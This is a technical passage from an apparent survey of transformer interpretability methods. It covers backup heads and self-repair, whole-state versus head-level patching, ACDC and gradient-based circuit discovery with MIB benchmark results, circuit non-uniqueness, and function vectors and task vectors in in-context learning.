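Larger models do not always lose more ability when heads are removed. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports that removing the five strongest induction heads reduced models' ability to continue repeated text by 3.6% to 63.7%, with the smallest loss in GPT-2 large. But a small loss may just reflect redundancy, where many other heads were already doing the same job, rather than self-repair, where heads change their behaviour in response to the ablation.

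A layer can also partly cancel the previous layer's update in an undamaged model. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) subtracted consecutive residual states to get each block's update. In five of seven model families, a block's update tended to point partly against the previous block's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. The opposition grew when they strengthened the earlier update. Removing a block in such a model also removes some of the next block's opposition to it, which looks like self-repair. GPT-2 did not show this pattern, so the pattern does not explain GPT-2's backup heads.

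### Why replacing a whole state is different

Removing one head leaves the rest of the residual state in place. If the original state is *x* and the head's output is *o*, later layers receive *x* − *o*, which may not match any state that real text would produce. This state may still encode, for example, that a name is needed, but no longer contain the name itself. Backup heads can then supply the missing name.

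Replacing the whole residual-stream state gives later layers at that position a vector that occurred in another run. If the name movers have already acted, the new state includes their output from that run. No contribution is missing, so the backup heads have nothing to compensate for. A successful whole-state patch therefore provides little evidence of how the model would behave after losing a component.

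However, the other positions still hold their original states, which can cause a mismatch. Suppose the original sentence mentions Mary and John, and a researcher replaces the last token's state after layer 9 with one from a sentence about Alice and Tom. The new state favours "Alice". Head 10.7 would suppress that name by attending to its earlier occurrence, but the earlier positions contain only Mary and John. The patched model may therefore favour "Alice" more strongly than the model did in the run that supplied the state. If both sentences use the same two names, as in the TransformerLens sweep, 10.7 can still attend to the name. Replacing the states at every position also removes the mismatch.

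To study self-repair through the residual stream, a researcher has to remove a layer's update and leave the rest of the state alone. In GPT-2 small, this does not reproduce the original knockout of the name movers, because removing attention layer 9 at the last token takes out heads 9.0 and 9.7 along with two name movers, and leaves name mover 10.0 in place.

### Removing layers in turn

Gong and colleagues found backup heads by removing the name movers and then measuring how much more each remaining head mattered. This method ranked a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When they instead removed three unrelated heads, whose removal did similar damage, the figure fell to 40%, below chance. They also proved that a completely inactive backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant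 component until the main component is removed.

The same test works for layers. Let *m*(*S*) be the logit difference after removing the attention layers in *S* at the last token. The increase in layer 10's importance once layer 9 is gone is

$$\Gamma = [m(9) - m(9,10)] - [m(\varnothing) - m(10)]$$

Suppose the intact model scores 3.5. Removing layer 9 gives 2.5, removing layer 10 gives 4.0, and removing both gives 1.5. Layer 10 then lowers the score by 0.5 when layer 9 is present and raises it by 1.0 when layer 9 is absent, so Γ is 1.5. The order of removal also matters, since layer 9 appears to contribute 1.0 if it is removed first but 2.5 if it is removed after layer 10.

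Swapping the two layers in the formula gives the same Γ, so Γ alone cannot identify which layer compensates. It must be the later one, because only the later layer can respond to the earlier one. A researcher with access to x_pre and x_mid can also test this by removing layer 9 while holding layer 10's attention output at its original value. If the score falls further than when layer 10 is free to respond, layer 10's response was helping.

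These tests can locate compensation in a layer, but they can't identify the heads responsible. In the example, layer 10's contribution rises from −0.5 to 1.0. Its negative head might have weakened from −1.0 to 0 while its copying heads rose from 0.5 to 1.0, or the negative head might have stayed at −1.0 while the copying heads rose to 2.0. Weakening the negative head and strengthening the copying heads both raise the logit of "Mary", so looking at the two names' logits separately would not distinguish these cases. Removing more layers would not either, because later layers receive the same sum in both cases.

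Even the layer-level result can be hard to interpret when neighbouring layers depend on each other. *Accordion* (2026) tests a model that runs some of its layers twice. Removing the second-pass updates of layers 7, 8 and 9 one at a time raised the prediction loss by a total of 24.65 thousandths of a nat, but removing all three together raised it by only 8.07. With backups, the joint damage should exceed the sum, as it did by a factor of 1.9 when Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and their backups. For layers 7, 11 and 15, which are further apart, the sum was 16.32 and the joint effect 16.49. This may be because adjacent layers adjust to each other's updates, so removing only one leaves the others responding to an update that is no longer there. If two layers both back each other up and depend on each other in this way, the two effects could cancel and leave Γ near zero.

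## Automated circuit discovery with layers in place of heads

Removing layers one or two at a time tests only the combinations a researcher chooses. Automated circuit discovery tests every connection in a model and keeps those that matter for one behaviour. Researchers usually apply it to graphs of attention heads and MLPs, but the same algorithms can run on a graph of whole layers, which is small enough to search with access only to residual-stream activations.

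### How ACDC works

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, introduced ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery) to automate patching experiments that researchers had been doing by hand. It treats the model as a graph whose nodes are the model's components, plus one node for the input and one for the output. An edge runs from each component to every later one that can read its output from the residual stream. The researcher supplies a set of original inputs, a counterfactual for each and a threshold τ. ACDC then proceeds as follows:

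1. Run the counterfactual inputs and store every component's output.
2. Start from the complete graph and visit the nodes in order, from the output back to the input.
3. At each node, try cutting the incoming edges one at a time, starting with the latest sender. To cut an edge, give the receiver the sender's counterfactual output and leave the sender's other edges alone.
4. Compare the model's predictions with those of the intact model. If the cut moves them further away by less than τ, make it permanent. Otherwise restore the edge.
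5. Return the edges that remain.

The usual measure of distance is the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. If *G* is the full model and *H* the graph so far, ACDC removes edge *e* when

$$D_{KL}(G \,\|\, H \setminus e) - D_{KL}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau$$

Conmy and colleagues preferred this metric to the logit difference, which can be higher for a circuit than for the full model. In one run on the indirect-object task, the logit difference ranged from 1.5 to 5.0 as edges were removed.

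Because every cut stays in place, the order of testing can change the result. If two components both write the answer and either is enough, ACDC can cut whichever it tests first, but then has to keep the other. Conmy and colleagues saw an effect of this kind on a text-repetition task, where the order in which ACDC visited the heads changed how good the circuits were.

### The greater-than task

One of ACDC's tests used a circuit that Hanna, Liu and Variengien had found by hand in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023). They prompted GPT-2 small with text like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the next two digits should be above 32. Their score was the total probability of the two-digit numbers above the start year's last two digits, minus the total probability of the others. GPT-2 small averaged 81.7%. In the counterfactual inputs, the start year ended in 01,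 so almost any end year was acceptable.

Path patching back from the output identified seven heads (5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.10, 8.8, 8.11 and 9.1) and the MLPs in layers 8 to 11. The heads attend from the last token to the start year and copy it to the last position. Two of them, 5.5 and 6.9, are induction heads in the indirect-object circuit. That makes sense, because the last token is "17" and an induction head would attend to the token after the earlier "17", which is "32".

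The MLPs do the comparison. MLPs 9 and 10 raise the logits of the years after the start year, and MLP 11 raises the logits of roughly the first 50 of those years. MLP 8 affects the output mainly through the other three. The table gives the drop in performance when Hanna and colleagues patched each MLP's direct route to the output, or its routes through later MLPs.

| MLP | Direct route patched | Routes through later MLPs patched |
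|---|---|---|
| 8 | 14% | 39% |
| 9 | 28% | 32% |
| 10 | 56% | 16% |

The score was still 72.7% when everything outside the circuit received the counterfactual input, but fell to −36.6% when only the circuit received it.

This analysis treats each MLP as a single node, whose output is x_post minus x_mid, so a researcher with whole residual states could reach all of these findings about the MLPs. Even one state per block would be fairly adequate in blocks 10 and 11, which contain none of the seven heads. Whole states would not show how many heads are at work in attention layers 5 to 9, but this matters less than in the indirect-object circuit because all seven do much the same job at the same position. Whole states would also hide what happens inside an MLP. In MLP 10, no single neuron computes greater-than, but the sum of the ten most important neurons roughly does.

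Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC on this task with a graph of 32,923 edges. It kept 68, all of which were in their 262-edge version of the hand-made circuit. These edges included all five types of component in that circuit, but ACDC left out about three-quarters of the circuit's edges. Some of the omitted edges may not belong there, since Conmy and colleagues had connected every member of one group to every member of the next. They warn that such reference circuits probably contain unnecessary edges.

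The 68-edge result also comes from one favourable threshold. Conmy and colleagues scored ACDC across many thresholds, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0.5 is about chance. ACDC got 0.46 with the probability score used for the 68-edge run and 0.85 with KL divergence.

On the indirect-object task, one ACDC run recovered nine heads, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues reported, but missed the negative name movers. ACDC never found those heads when it maximised the logit difference. It found them only with KL divergence and a very low threshold, which also let in heads that Wang and colleagues had not reported, such as 9.2 and 11.11.

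Merging heads into layers would make this problem worse. Attention layer 10 lowers the logit difference overall, although it contains name mover 10.0. A search that maximised the logit difference would cut the edge from that layer to the output and lose the name mover too. A search using KL divergence would probably keep the edge, but the result would not show that the edge carries two opposed signals.

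### Counting the edges

If every node connects to every later node, a graph of *n* nodes has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 edges. GPT-2 small has 12 attention layers and 12 MLPs, which together with the input and output make 26 nodes and 325 edges. Treating each block as one node reduces this to 14 nodes and 91 edges.

| Nodes | Edges in GPT-2 small |
|---|---|
| Heads, with separate queries, keys and values, and MLPs | 32,923 |
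| Heads and MLPs | 11,611 |
| Attention layers and MLPs | 325 |
| Blocks | 91 |

A graph can also have a separate node for each token position. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) counts about 593,000 edges for one version of the indirect-object task when the nodes are heads and MLPs. A graph with whole layers as nodes would have 19,645 edges for a 15-token sentence. Separating positions therefore adds considerable detail to a layer graph, and is possible with whole-state access.

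ACDC needs one forward pass for each candidate edge (*CircuitKIT*, 2026), so 325 edges would take 325 passes if the tool could calculate its edits during a run. A tool that needs every addition in advance takes longer. Cutting one edge requires an addition before the receiver and a subtraction after it, as in the earlier method for blocks. Once several edges are cut, the senders' outputs change too, so the researcher has to calculate the new additions in order, working forward through the model. That takes up to 25 passes for each graph tested, or up to 8,125 for the whole search, which is a quarter of the number the head graph needs.

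For the greater-than task, a successful search would return something close to the known circuit. As Hanna and colleagues describe it, the part of the circuit from the seven heads to the output has 24 edges: seven from heads to MLPs, seven from heads to the output, six between MLPs and four from MLPs to the output. Merging the heads into their five layers leaves 20 edges. The layer graph would show the start year arriving through attention layers 5 to 9 and the comparison building up over four MLPs.

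Few researchers seem to have run a layer-level circuit search for its own sake. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) first defines its graph with whole attention layers and MLPs as nodes, then describes how to split the attention layers into heads. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) allows nodes ranging from entire layers down to neurons.

*K-MSHC* (2025) uses layers to narrow a search for heads. It slides a window across neighbouring layers, ablates all the heads in the window and records the drop in performance. Each layer's score is the smallest drop from any window that includes it, so a layer scores highly only if every such window causes a large drop. The algorithm then searches for individual heads inside the highest-scoring layers. Someone with access to x_pre and x_mid could carry out the layer stage, but would need the weights to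 search for individual heads.

### Replacing patches with gradients

Testing every edge takes too long on large head graphs. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda proposed using gradients to estimate the effects of all the patches at once. A gradient measures how much the output score would change for a tiny change in an activation, so multiplying it by the difference in that activation between the two runs estimates the patch's effect. All the estimates together take two forward passes and one backward pass to compute the gradients. Nanda calculated that this would make patching every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL about 30,000 times faster.

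Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies the idea to connections. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) gives the score of an edge from sender *u* to receiver *v* as

$$(\tilde z_u - z_u)^{\top}\, \nabla_v m$$

where *z<sub>u</sub>* and *z̃<sub>u</sub>* are the sender's outputs on the original and counterfactual inputs, and ∇<sub>v</sub>*m* is the gradient of the score *m* with respect to the receiver's input.

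The estimate fails when the gradient at the starting point is close to zero. Suppose the score is max(0, *a* − 2) and a patch raises *a* from 1 to 5. The true effect is 3, but the gradient at 1 is zero, so the estimate is also zero. The same paper's remedy, EAP-IG (IG for integrated gradients), averages the gradient over several points between the two inputs. With five evenly spaced points (1.8, 2.6, 3.4, 4.2 and 5), the gradient is 0 at the first and 1 at the rest, so the average is 0.8. Multiplying by the change of 4 gives an estimate of 3.2. Five points were enough in practice. *Beyond Patching* (2026) points out that all these methods need a counterfactual input aligned with the original.

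Nanda compared the estimates with the effects of real patches on the indirect-object task. They were accurate for head outputs and for most layer outputs, but inaccurate for MLP 0 and for whole residual-stream states. Much of the error for whole states comes from normalisation. Suppose the model divides a two-dimensional state by its length, and the score is the second coordinate minus the first. Replacing (1, 0) with (0, 1) changes the score from −1 to 1, a difference of 2. But at (1, 0), a small change in the first coordinate only alters the length, which normalisation removes. The gradient is therefore (0, 1), and the estimated effect is 1, half the true value. Nanda had expected the approximation to work almost perfectly near the final layer, but it failed there too because of normalisation.

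This weakness only partly limits a search over layers. An edge between two layers carries one layer's output, which is usually a small part of the residual state, and Nanda found the approximation good for most layer outputs. It would be doubtful for edges from the input and from MLP 0.

Access to gradients is a bigger difficulty, because inference engines such as vLLM normally run only forward passes. A researcher could instead add a small fraction of the change to the residual stream and scale up the result, but this takes one run per edge, as many as exact patching. With only 325 edges, exact patching is feasible anyway.

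Attribution scores for attention layers also obscure individual heads. The scores are linear, so a layer's score is exactly the sum of its heads' scores, and heads with opposite effects partly cancel. Nanda did find one advantage of attribution for individual heads. It can identify backup heads as important even when a full patch shows no effect, because the backup heads' response cancels out over the full patch but not over a tiny change.

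### Benchmark results

Mueller and colleagues' MIB benchmark compares these methods on four tasks. Its score for departures from the full model's behaviour is called the circuit-model distance, and zero is best. Mueller and colleagues report these distances on the indirect-object task:

| Method | GPT-2 small | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of edges | 0.02 | Too slow to run |
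| EAP | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| EAP-IG, interpolating inputs | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Attribution patching of nodes | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| The same with integrated gradients | 0.27 | 0.19 |

EAP-IG with interpolated inputs did best on average across the tasks and models. Exact patching was not always better than its approximations. On Qwen 2.5 it scored 0.49, against 0.02 for EAP-IG (lower is better), perhaps because it took so long to run that Mueller and colleagues had to use fewer examples. Exact patching also tests each edge alone, and the results may not predict the effect of removing many edges at once.

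Circuits made of whole nodes did badly, and Mueller and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the benchmark measures a circuit's size by counting all the outgoing edges of each included node. Circuits made of whole layers would be penalised even more. In GPT-2 small, an edge from one attention layer to another represents 432 connections between heads, about 1.3% of the head graph, so circuits at the benchmark's four smallest sizes, from 0.1% to 1%, could not include even one such edge. A poor score would therefore reflect the number of head connections a layer circuit contains by construction, not a failure to explain the behaviour.

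Later work has improved the scores for head graphs. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition with eight new methods for finding circuits. One team averaged the scores of several existing methods. Another noticed that some edges help on certain examples and hurt on others, and filtered out edges whose sign was unstable. This team had especially good circuit-model distances, such as 0.01 for Qwen 2.5 on the indirect-object task, but did worse than plain EAP-IG on multiple-choice questions with Llama. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* replaced the gradient with an estimate called RelP and found that it works well for both neurons and edges between large components.

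Some of the apparent progress depends on the choice of score. MIB's other measure, the circuit performance ratio, keeps rising when a circuit outperforms the model. A circuit that matched the model at every size would score 1. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, the averaging team's best method scored 2.43 and EAP-IG scored 1.85. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) introduced a method that learns its attributions and compared it with tuned baselines on the same ratio. *Slaying the Hydra* found that most of that method's lead on MIB came from circuits outperforming the model, and that the method *Slaying the Hydra* proposed was ahead on circuit-model distance. The distance is more useful for working out what a model normally does.

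### Different circuits, same behaviour

A fine-grained circuit is worth the extra access only if its details are facts about the model. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested whether they are by running ACDC repeatedly on one task. The model is given a sequence such as A B C D, then some unrelated words, then A B C again, and has to produce D. They drew the words from four frequency bands, plus a mixed control. Three samples per condition on each of five Pythia models, ranging from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, gave 75 circuits.

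The circuits differed a lot, even for the same model and frequency band. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of edges appeared in all three circuits from a band. Yet each circuit worked about as well on another sample's test data as on its own, with accuracy ratios between 0.99 and 1.02.

Makou and colleagues also found that circuits from different bands were less specialised than they first seemed. Edges found in only one condition achieved nothing by themselves. Adding them to the edges shared by all five conditions raised accuracy, but in the largest model it helped almost as much on other bands, where the gain was 97% of that on the band the edges came from. In models above 70 million parameters, edges shared by at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the accuracy that the fully shared edges lacked.

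The circuits were only partly interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits from common words scored 71.7% on rarer words, while circuits from rarer words scored 92.1% on common ones. Makou and colleagues attribute the difference to the rare-word circuits being larger and containing most of the others' edges. They also checked that their tests could detect specialisation, using small transformers trained to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. In these transformers, the method found circuits that differed in function.

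The study also warns that evaluating a circuit on a coarse graph can make an incomplete explanation look almost perfect. Researchers often evaluate a circuit by keeping everything that its chosen heads and MLPs send out, including connections the search rejected. In the largest Pythia model, restoring these connections raised the accuracy of the fully shared edges from about 12% to about 97%.

A graph of whole layers restores still more, since keeping one edge between two attention layers in that model keeps all 256 connections between their heads. The 85-point figure shows that a coarse circuit can be accurate without identifying the connections responsible, but it doesn't measure the error of a layer graph, because Makou and colleagues did not merge heads into layers.

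Merging the heads would probably make the 75 circuits look more alike simply because the layer graph has fewer possible edges. In the largest model, the average circuit has about 2,250 edges between heads and MLPs. The corresponding layer graph has only 1,201 possible edges, so the merged circuit could include most of them. Two circuits that both include nearly every layer will look similar whatever the model is doing.

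Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found an even stronger form of non-uniqueness in MLPs small enough to check every possible explanation. They trained the MLPs on Boolean functions, which map true or false inputs to a true or false output. Several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and one circuit could support several interpretations. Starting from a proposed algorithm did not help, because different algorithms fitted the same network equally well. These networks are far simpler than a language model and have no attention heads, but Makou and colleagues' results suggest that the problem persists in larger networks.

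A search over layers loses real structure, because it discards stable heads along with interchangeable edges. The instability in Makou and colleagues' circuits was mostly in the choice of connections, while the main copying heads were stable. In the largest model, all 25 heads with the standard induction attention pattern were in the part of the circuit shared by every condition.

A coarser graph does not guarantee a unique answer either. Layers can back each other up, as heads can, and ACDC would then keep whichever it tested last. Makou and colleagues recommend extracting a circuit several times and keeping the edges that appear in most of the results. Their experiments took about 736 GPU-hours, but the layer-level graph of GPT-2 small has only 325 edges, so a researcher could repeat the search in many different orders.

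## Learning a task from examples: function vectors and task vectors

The circuits described so far each carry out one fixed task. A model can also learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. Given "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", a model may answer "Yellow", although nothing in the prompt names the task. In October 2023 two groups independently reported that such examples leave a compact representation of the task at the prompt's last token. Transferring this representation to a prompt without examples makes the model do the same task. One group moved whole residual-stream states and the other worked with single heads, so comparing their results shows fairly directly what access to heads adds.

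### Replacing one whole state

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, tested seven models from the LLaMA, GPT-J and Pythia families, with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters. Their 18 tasks included naming a country's capital, translating a word and giving the next letter of the alphabet, always with a one-token answer. The procedure was:

1. Run a prompt that contains the examples followed by a dummy query, such as "Plum →".
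2. Save the residual-stream state at the final arrow after layer *L*. This is the task vector.
3. Run a second prompt that contains only the real query, "Corn →".
4. Overwrite the arrow's state after layer *L* with the task vector, and let the remaining layers produce the answer.

The dummy query keeps the real query out of the saved state, and the second prompt contains no examples. The examples can therefore affect the output only through that single saved vector.

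The patched models kept about 80% to 90% of the accuracy they had with examples in the prompt. Without the patch they reached only 10% to 20%. Hendel and colleagues chose *L* using a separate set of queries, and an intermediate layer worked best in every model. This makes sense because an early state does not yet contain much information from the examples, while a late one probably contains the answer to the dummy query.

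Some results were weaker than the averages. In the smallest Pythia model, accuracy on English-to-Spanish translation was 76% with examples and 26% with the task vector. But when the method worked, the task vector could override examples that were still in the prompt. In one test, the prompt showed past tenses and the task vector came from examples of "-ing" forms, and the model gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time.

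All of this requires only residual-stream access. If the tool cannot overwrite a state directly, the researcher can add the task vector minus the arrow's current state in step 4, which leaves exactly the task vector in place. The experiment does not show how the model builds the vector, and Hendel and colleagues left that question open.

### Scoring the heads

*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) also began with whole states. The researchers averaged the last token's state over prompts that gave examples of antonyms, then added the average at layer 12 of GPT-J on prompts without examples. The model gave the right antonym 24.3% of the time. To find a more effective vector, they examined the attention heads of five models: GPT-J, GPT-NeoX and three sizes of Llama 2, the largest with 70 billion parameters. They used more than 40 tasks in all.

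1. For each task, run 100 prompts with ten examples each and average every head's output at the last token.
2. Make corrupted prompts by shuffling the answers among the examples, so that the examples no longer show the task.
3. Run the corrupted prompts, replacing one head's output with its average from step 1. Record how much the probability of the right answer rises.
4. Average these rises over prompts and tasks, and keep the heads with the highest scores.
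5. For any one task, add up the average outputs of those heads.

The result is the task's function vector:

$$v_t = \sum_{(\ell,j)\in\mathcal{A}} \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}$$

Here $\bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}$ is the average output of head *j* in layer *ℓ* on task *t*, and $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of chosen heads. Todd and colleagues chose 10 of GPT-J's 448 heads and 100 heads in the largest Llama 2. Single heads had small effects, and even the best one in GPT-J raised the probability of the right answer by about 0.05 on average.

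They added the function vector to the last token's state about a third of the way through each model (layer 9 in GPT-J). The table gives average accuracy on six tasks, counting only queries the model answered correctly when given ten proper examples.

| Model and vector added | Shuffled examples | No examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, none | 39.1% | 5.5% |
| GPT-J, average whole state | 79.5% | 9.5% |
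| GPT-J, function vector | 90.8% | 57.5% |
| Llama 2 70B, none | 52.3% | 8.2% |
| Llama 2 70B, function vector | 96.5% | 83.8% |

Adding the vector in roughly the last third of the layers had almost no effect. The vector therefore probably triggers a computation in later layers, since a vector that only raised the logits of the right words should also work when added in those last layers.

### Adding or replacing

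The 9.5% for whole states seems to contradict Hendel and colleagues, but the two groups intervened differently. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, put both methods into one formula:

$$h \leftarrow \alpha h + \lambda v$$

Here *h* is the current state and *v* is the vector. Task vectors use α = 0, which erases the current state, while function vectors use α = 1, which keeps it.

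As a simplified example of why this matters, suppose the last token's state contains a part *q* about the query and a background *n* that every prompt in this format shares. The average state from prompts with examples contains a task part *t* and the same background *n*.

| Intervention | Resulting state |
|---|---|
| Replace the state with the average | *t* + *n* |
| Add the average | *q* + *t* + 2*n* |
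| Add an ideal function vector | *q* + *t* + *n* |

Replacement loses *q*, but later attention layers can read it again from the query's position. Adding the average doubles the background *n*, which may push the state outside the range later layers can handle. Todd and colleagues' comparison is therefore good evidence against adding whole states, but not against replacing them. A researcher without access to heads could also subtract the average state on shuffled prompts, (*t* + *n*) − *n* = *t*, and add only the difference, though this would still mix the outputs of every head and MLP up to the chosen layer.

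A function vector is more than a cleaner version of a task vector, because it can include outputs from heads in later layers. Todd and colleagues added GPT-J's function vector at layer 9, but two of the ten heads in the sum, 12.10 and 24.6, come after that layer, so a state saved there cannot contain their outputs. When Todd and colleagues instead added each head's average output at its own layer, the results were about as good overall, though worse for French translation and better for past tenses.

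| Question | Whole states | Single heads |
|---|---|---|
| Does a transferable representation exist? | Yes | Yes |
| Where does it work best? | Last token, middle layers | Last token, early to middle layers |
| Which heads write it? | Unknown | A small set, mostly attending to the example answers |
| Can it be built without head outputs? | Yes, by replacing the state | Adding an average state is much weaker |

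The accuracy figures from the two studies are not comparable, because the prompts, tasks and choice of layer all differed, and Todd and colleagues excluded queries that the model answered incorrectly when given examples.

A researcher who has the weights could recompute the head outputs and build function vectors from them. Even the patching in step 3 may be unnecessary, because *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) selects heads by how much their average outputs on a task differ from a baseline, which takes one forward pass per prompt.

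Without the model's weights, the nearest substitute for scoring individual heads is to score each layer's whole update. GPT-J has 28 layers, and each layer's update includes the output of 16 heads. *Learning Task Representations from In-Context Learning* (2025) criticises function vectors for counting all the chosen heads equally, and learns a separate weight for each. Using a layer's whole update makes this problem worse because it also gives irrelevant heads full weight.

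### Which tokens carry the task

Whole-state patching can distinguish token positions just as well as head patching can. Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) used it in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* to find where in a prompt the task vector appears. They applied Hendel and colleagues' method to Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models, taking states from different punctuation and formatting tokens.

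The state at the colon just before an answer transferred the task well. States at most other formatting tokens did not, although a simple classifier could identify the task from them. A researcher who used only the classifier would have concluded that the task was available almost everywhere.

On 12 of 14 simple tasks, task vectors improved as the prompt included more examples. In the two exceptions, the model had to count the colours or the fruits in a list of three words. Even with 32 examples, the vectors recovered less than half the accuracy that the Gemma models reached with the examples in the prompt. Li and colleagues suggest that counting needs extra steps that the model does not condense into one token's state. They report consistent results with other ways of extracting the task representation, including function vectors.

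It is less clear how the colon's state comes to summarise several examples. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a task vector is a linear combination of the examples. If so, ordinary attention could form much of this combination, since it outputs weighted sums, but the conjecture does not identify any particular heads.

### Function-vector heads and induction heads

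Induction heads, which also help detect the repeated name in the indirect-object circuit, were the earlier explanation for in-context learning. Three of the ten heads that Todd and colleagues chose in GPT-J also act as induction heads on repeated random tokens, so the induction-head and function-vector explanations might describe the same heads.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared function-vector heads with induction heads in 12 models with up to 7 billion parameters. They took the top 2% of heads by each score. In seven models the two groups had no heads in common, and in the others the overlap was 5% to 15%. But the two scores were correlated. In most models, the function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile by induction score, and the induction heads ranked about as high by function-vector score.

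This correlation can make ablation results misleading. Removing the top induction heads lowers accuracy, but some of those heads also carry function vectors. When Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads but kept the top function-vector heads, models with more than a billion parameters lost about as much accuracy as when random heads were removed. Removing function-vector heads while keeping induction heads still lowered accuracy substantially.

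Earlier studies had also used a different measure, which compares how well a model predicts the 500th and the 50th token of a text. On that measure, induction heads mattered more in all but the smallest models.

Function-vector heads lie only slightly deeper than induction heads on average, so ablating a whole layer would often remove some of both. Layer-level ablation could therefore show that the middle layers matter for in-context learning, but not which of the two mechanisms is responsible.

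Yin and Steinhardt also followed seven Pythia models through training. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads began as induction heads, but no head changed in the other direction. A researcher with only residual-stream states could test task vectors at each checkpoint to find when they begin to work, but could not tell from this whether one head had changed its role or a different head in the same layer had taken over.

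### Three layers or four heads

In *In-Context Fixation*, Liu (2026) found that if all eight examples in a prompt have the label "cat", Pythia-1B never prefers "dog", even for a description of a dog. Liu then patched this run with attention outputs from a prompt whose examples had correct labels. Patching the attention outputs of layers 7, 10 and 11 recovered 98.4% of the lost probability of "dog", and patching heads 7.2, 8.0, 10.4 and 10.5 recovered 87.6%.

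The two sets only partly match. Head 8.0 was the second most effective single head, yet layer 8 recovered less than 11% when patched alone. Liu also tried all 560 combinations of three layers, and layers 7, 8 and 11 worked best. Patching layers together therefore revealed that layer 8 contributed more than single-layer patching had suggested, but it could not show that four of the model's 128 heads were enough to produce most of the effect.

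In Pythia's parallel blocks, residual states give only the sum of the attention and MLP outputs. Patching the MLPs alone made little difference here, and replacing each block's whole update would probably have led to much the same conclusion.

Neither kind of patch identifies heads that the behaviour requires. When Liu removed heads 10.5 and 11.2, the largest direct contributors to the wrong label, the model still did not answer "dog".

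### The latent symbolic circuit

The claims in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) depend more heavily on single heads. The prompts show triples of arbitrary words in the pattern ABA or ABB, and the model has to finish a new triple. Earlier work had divided the heads involved into three stages.

| Stage | What the heads do | Where they write |
|---|---|---|
| Abstraction | Turn words into variables such as A and B | Third word of each example |
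| Induction | Work out which variable comes next | Last token |
| Retrieval | Find the word that this variable stands for | Last token |

Wessel patched heads one at a time in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B, using one to ten examples. To separate the stages that share a position, Wessel used counterfactual inputs that changed either the rule or the answer word and kept the other the same.

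Gemma's accuracy on ABA rose from 17% with one example to 99% with ten. The leading heads stayed mostly the same, but their effects grew by up to eight times. Wessel concludes that examples strengthen a circuit that already exists in the weights. In support of this, copying the outputs of seven induction heads and nine retrieval heads from a ten-example run into a prompt with no examples raised accuracy from 1% to 56%. Copying only the retrieval heads' outputs raised it to 18%.

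A function vector built from 29 heads did better still, reaching 86%. Accuracy fell to 13% when Wessel removed the retrieval heads, but only to 65% without the induction heads. On ABB, removing the induction heads made no difference. The vector can therefore replace much of what the induction heads do, but it needs the retrieval heads to turn the rule into a word. However, Wessel had multiplied the vector by 25. Without this scaling, it raised accuracy only to 2%, so the experiment may overstate how closely the vector imitates real examples.

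Whole residual-stream states can separate some of these stages because the abstraction heads write at different positions from the others. In Llama, the stages also differ by layer, with the strongest induction heads all in layers 10 to 15 and the strongest retrieval heads in layers 16 to 31. A researcher could patch the last token's state after layer 15 from one prompt into another that uses different words. If the model completed the second prompt's triple correctly with a word from that prompt, the state would have carried the rule. If a state from a later layer produced a word from the first prompt, retrieval would already have happened.

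This works less well in Gemma, where head 17.3 is among the leading induction heads and 17.0 is among the leading retrieval heads, so removing retrieval from layer 17 while leaving induction intact requires access to single heads. In Qwen, head 24.31 ranks highly in both stages, so not every head belongs to only one stage. In all three models, one could use whole states to show that the same layers matter as examples accumulate, but not that the same heads do.

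### Where the vectors fail

Da Silva and colleagues tested both kinds of vector on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. They tried every layer, but performance varied widely and many models showed no improvement. The original studies had used only a handful of models.

The two methods can also give different results on similar models. Function vectors restored most of the lost accuracy in most of Yin and Steinhardt's models, but not in Pythia 2.8B. Hendel and colleagues' task vectors worked on most tasks in a Pythia model of that size. The choice of heads could explain the difference, but Yin and Steinhardt also used shuffled examples and a fixed layer, so the comparison does not prove that whole states contain something the heads lack.

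Some function vectors may fail because they are added at a poorly chosen layer or strength. Todd and colleagues' function vector for past tenses scored only 19.7% without examples. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) searched for the best layer and strength and reached 82% to 98% on the same kind of task in six models. Across the paper's 12 tasks, function vectors worked best where the model already did fairly well without examples, which suggests that they redirect existing abilities rather than teach new ones.

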